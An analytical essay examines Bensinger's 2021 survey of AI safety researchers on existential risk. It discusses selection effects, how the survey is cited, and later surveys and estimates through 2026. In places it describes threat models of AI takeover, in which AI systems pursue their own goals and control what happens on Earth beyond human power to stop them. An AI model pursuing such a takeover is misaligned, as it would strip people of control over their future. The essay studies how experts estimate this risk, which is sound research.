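Even if all 117 recipients had replied honestly, their average could still be a poor guide to the actual risk. In the comments on his draft report, Carlsmith wrote that safety researchers' position is not comparable to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the United Nations, and that strong selection effects are obviously at work. Another commenter wrote that people are more likely to work on AI safety if they think a catastrophe is likely, so anyone who uses their beliefs as evidence should correct for that.

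Suppose five equally well-informed people put the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Their mean is about 15% and their median is 10%. If only those at 10% or above go into AI safety, a survey of the field finds a mean of 23% and a median of 20%. The median doubles even if everyone in the field replies honestly. A commenter on the EA Forum later compared this to polling specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom are theists, to find out what philosophers in general believe about God.

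Bensinger liked the idea of the correction but thought it had limits. If the credible range were 1–10% and 80% of the field gave estimates above it, many of them far above, he would conclude that something was seriously wrong with the field.

The commenter who described the mechanism also gave a reason why the correction might go the other way. The example assumes that the five people differ only by random error. If the two most worried people instead joined the field early because they had noticed a real warning sign that the others missed, the 23% average of those who joined would be closer to the truth than the 15% average of all five. The right direction for the correction depends on why people disagree, and the survey has no data on that.

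Later evidence fits both accounts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. (P(doom) is an informal term for a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe.) Learning the arguments may make people more worried, which would be a reason to give safety researchers' views extra weight. But people who are already worried also have more reason to learn the arguments, and surveying each person only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

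## How has the survey been cited, and how do later surveys compare?

Bensinger published his averages with warnings about who had answered and what the averages did not cover. Others omit most of these warnings when they quote the results.

The shortest version is in *List of p(doom) values* by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI systems. The list has about 30 estimates, mostly from well-known individuals. One entry is labeled "AI Safety Researchers", with the note "Mean from 44 AI safety researchers in 2021" and a single percentage. But the survey asked two questions, with means of about 30% and 40%, and readers can't tell from the label which question the figure belongs to. Each mean is also about 10 points higher than the median and comes from 43 people, not 44.

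Neither question asked for p(doom) in PauseAI's sense, which covers any very bad outcome from AI. One of PauseAI's examples is a new biological weapon, created by AI, that kills a large part of the population. That wouldn't count towards Question 2 if terrorists had an obedient AI system design the weapon. PauseAI does warn readers that people define p(doom) differently and often give no time horizon. (It also lists the yearly risk of a shark attack, for comparison.)

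In a separate summary of opinion polls, PauseAI is more careful. It gives both medians, describes both questions, and mentions that some answers were near 1% and others near 99%, but it leaves out the year, the number of respondents and the response rate. Just above this, it lists two surveys of "AI researchers", one with a median of 5%. It calls Bensinger's respondents "AI safety researchers", and a reader who misses the word "safety" could think that the same group had answered both 5% and 30%.

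AI Impacts' catalogue *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) cites the survey most fully. It quotes both questions in full, refers to their accompanying notes, and explains who received the survey and how many replied. AI Impacts lists the 2021 survey with the August 2020 survey under safety and governance researchers, separately from six surveys of AI experts in general.

### Mostly a forum source

The LessWrong page for *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* lists 43 links to the survey from posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Nineteen of the links are in comments. The other 24 come from 17 different posts, seven of which appeared on both forums and so are counted twice.

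Of the 43 links, 32 date from 2022 and 2023, and they came in bursts. Nine are from April 2022, just after Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, published a very pessimistic post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Eleven are from March and April 2023, when he called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development. The only one since 2024 is in an August 2025 post called "Yudkowsky on 'Don't use p(doom)'".

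People on both sides of the argument have linked to the survey, including Yudkowsky in the forum version of his shutdown essay and Quintin Pope in a long list of objections to Yudkowsky's views. In the essay, Yudkowsky writes that many researchers expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it under roughly current conditions. The survey supports this only in part. Twelve of the 43 people answered 48% or more to Question 1, but the median was 20%. The comparison is also inexact, because respondents had to allow for the chance that humanity prepares better or takes longer, and could count catastrophes that leave people alive.

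Other writers have not cited the survey even where it was relevant. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* relies on AI Impacts' 2022 survey and quotations from individuals rather than the 2021 survey, which a MIRI employee ran. The 2022 survey is probably the better choice for a general audience, since its respondents, machine learning researchers, did not choose their careers because they feared AI. Field took his definition of AGI from a 2023 essay by Bensinger but did not cite the survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven people, drawing partly on PauseAI's list, but omits the average for the 44 researchers.

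The book's website also has an objection to p(doom) that applies to PauseAI's use of the survey. A single probability doesn't distinguish people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Bensinger's two questions partly make that distinction, as the gap between one MIRI researcher's answers (26% and 66%) shows, but it is lost in a list with one number per person or group.

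### Machine learning researchers

The table compares Question 2 with later surveys that asked for a probability.

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 43 people working on long-term AI risk | Question 2, no time limit | 30% | 40% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machine learning researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% | 16% |
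| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machine learning researchers | The same outcome because humans can't control AI, no time limit | 10% | 19% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machine learning researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

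In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. It paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part. It also checked the answers of respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median answer was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Bensinger had no comparable check, and his form was titled "Existential risk from AI".

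Of the three versions, the one about losing control of AI is the closest to Question 2. It also got the highest answers, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts gave each respondent one version at random, so the wording is the most likely cause of the higher answers.

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worries them most about AI, without suggesting any answers. Karanam reports in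 *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, compared with about 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This shows that few AI researchers bring up extinction unprompted, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Its latest published figures therefore predate much of the recent progress in AI.

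Field's 2025 survey can't fill that gap because he didn't ask for probabilities. He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", the average was 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Bensinger's and AI Impacts' results would suggest a difference in this direction, but the safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers had been on the same fellowship in Cambridge.

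Who is surveyed can affect the results more than almost anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' first question from people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the machine learning researchers' 16%. Differences in format and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but the audience was also self-selected.

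### The February 2026 summit

The later survey most similar to Bensinger's in its choice of participants took place before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. The table includes only the 59 respondents who let the organisers publish their answers. Those answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

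Respondents disagreed about what "permanent human disempowerment" includes, much as Bensinger's respondents had disagreed about "drastically less". One excluded futures in which people's considered preferences still have a major influence. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and considered disempowerment a significant possibility, but said it might not make the future bad.

When the organisers published the results on the EA Forum, a commenter objected that they had invited people partly for agreeing with one cluster of opinion and then presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. The commenter estimated that this cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also complained that attendees had received memos by some of the cluster's most central members before the survey.

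One of the organisers accepted that the group was heavily selected but thought the memos had less influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, many people had probably answered before reading them, and the answers still varied widely. The memos the commenter had in mind were about people using AI to seize power. They could easily have affected answers to the survey's questions about how to spend money and effort, but are less likely to have changed anyone's overall estimate of the risk.

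The choice of guests is a bigger problem for the 25% median. Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the main cluster, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning, and an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented. The direction of the bias is unclear because more guests from MIRI or PauseAI would probably have raised the median, while more academics would probably have lowered it.

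### Did opinion change between 2021 and 2026?

The summit's median of 25% lies between Bensinger's 20% and 30%, but the two surveys can't show that specialists' views hardly moved in five years, because they had different respondents and asked about different things. The summit question covered every cause, so a nuclear war without any AI involvement would count. But it had a deadline, and it excluded futures in which people stay in control and waste most of humanity's potential.

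Even if a later survey asked the same question and got the same answers, respondents' views could have changed a lot. For example, someone in 2021 might have thought AGI had a 75% chance of arriving before 2100 and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, which makes 30% overall. By 2026 the same person might be almost certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 but think it has only a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The total would still be about 30%.

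The summit's respondents gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Bensinger did not ask about dates, so his results don't show whether his respondents expected the danger in the 2030s or the 2080s. Measuring how opinion changed would require asking the same people the same questions again, but Bensinger told a reader in 2021 that his survey was a one-off.

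### What a question without a date leaves out

Two of the researchers who commented on Bensinger's draft questions have since given public warnings. In September 2026 one of them, Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). His estimate covered only extinction within the next decade, so he could consistently give a much higher answer to either of Bensinger's questions.

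Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, warning that the risk of AI taking over within three years is high. He meant by a takeover that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

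He gave numbers a week later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers rush ahead without precautions that would slow them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. One of his reasons was that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

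In 2023 Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 10 years start whenever someone builds such AI, so his estimate could have stayed at 46% even if he came to expect the danger decades sooner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the figure beside his name but omits the 10-year period and the definition of powerful AI.

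Question 2 has the same limitation. Someone who expected a steady risk of about 0.45% a year, which adds up to 30% over 80 years, would answer at least 30%. So would someone who expected the whole 30% to fall within the next three years, with no risk afterwards. Christiano's 10% for a single year is more than 20 times that steady rate.
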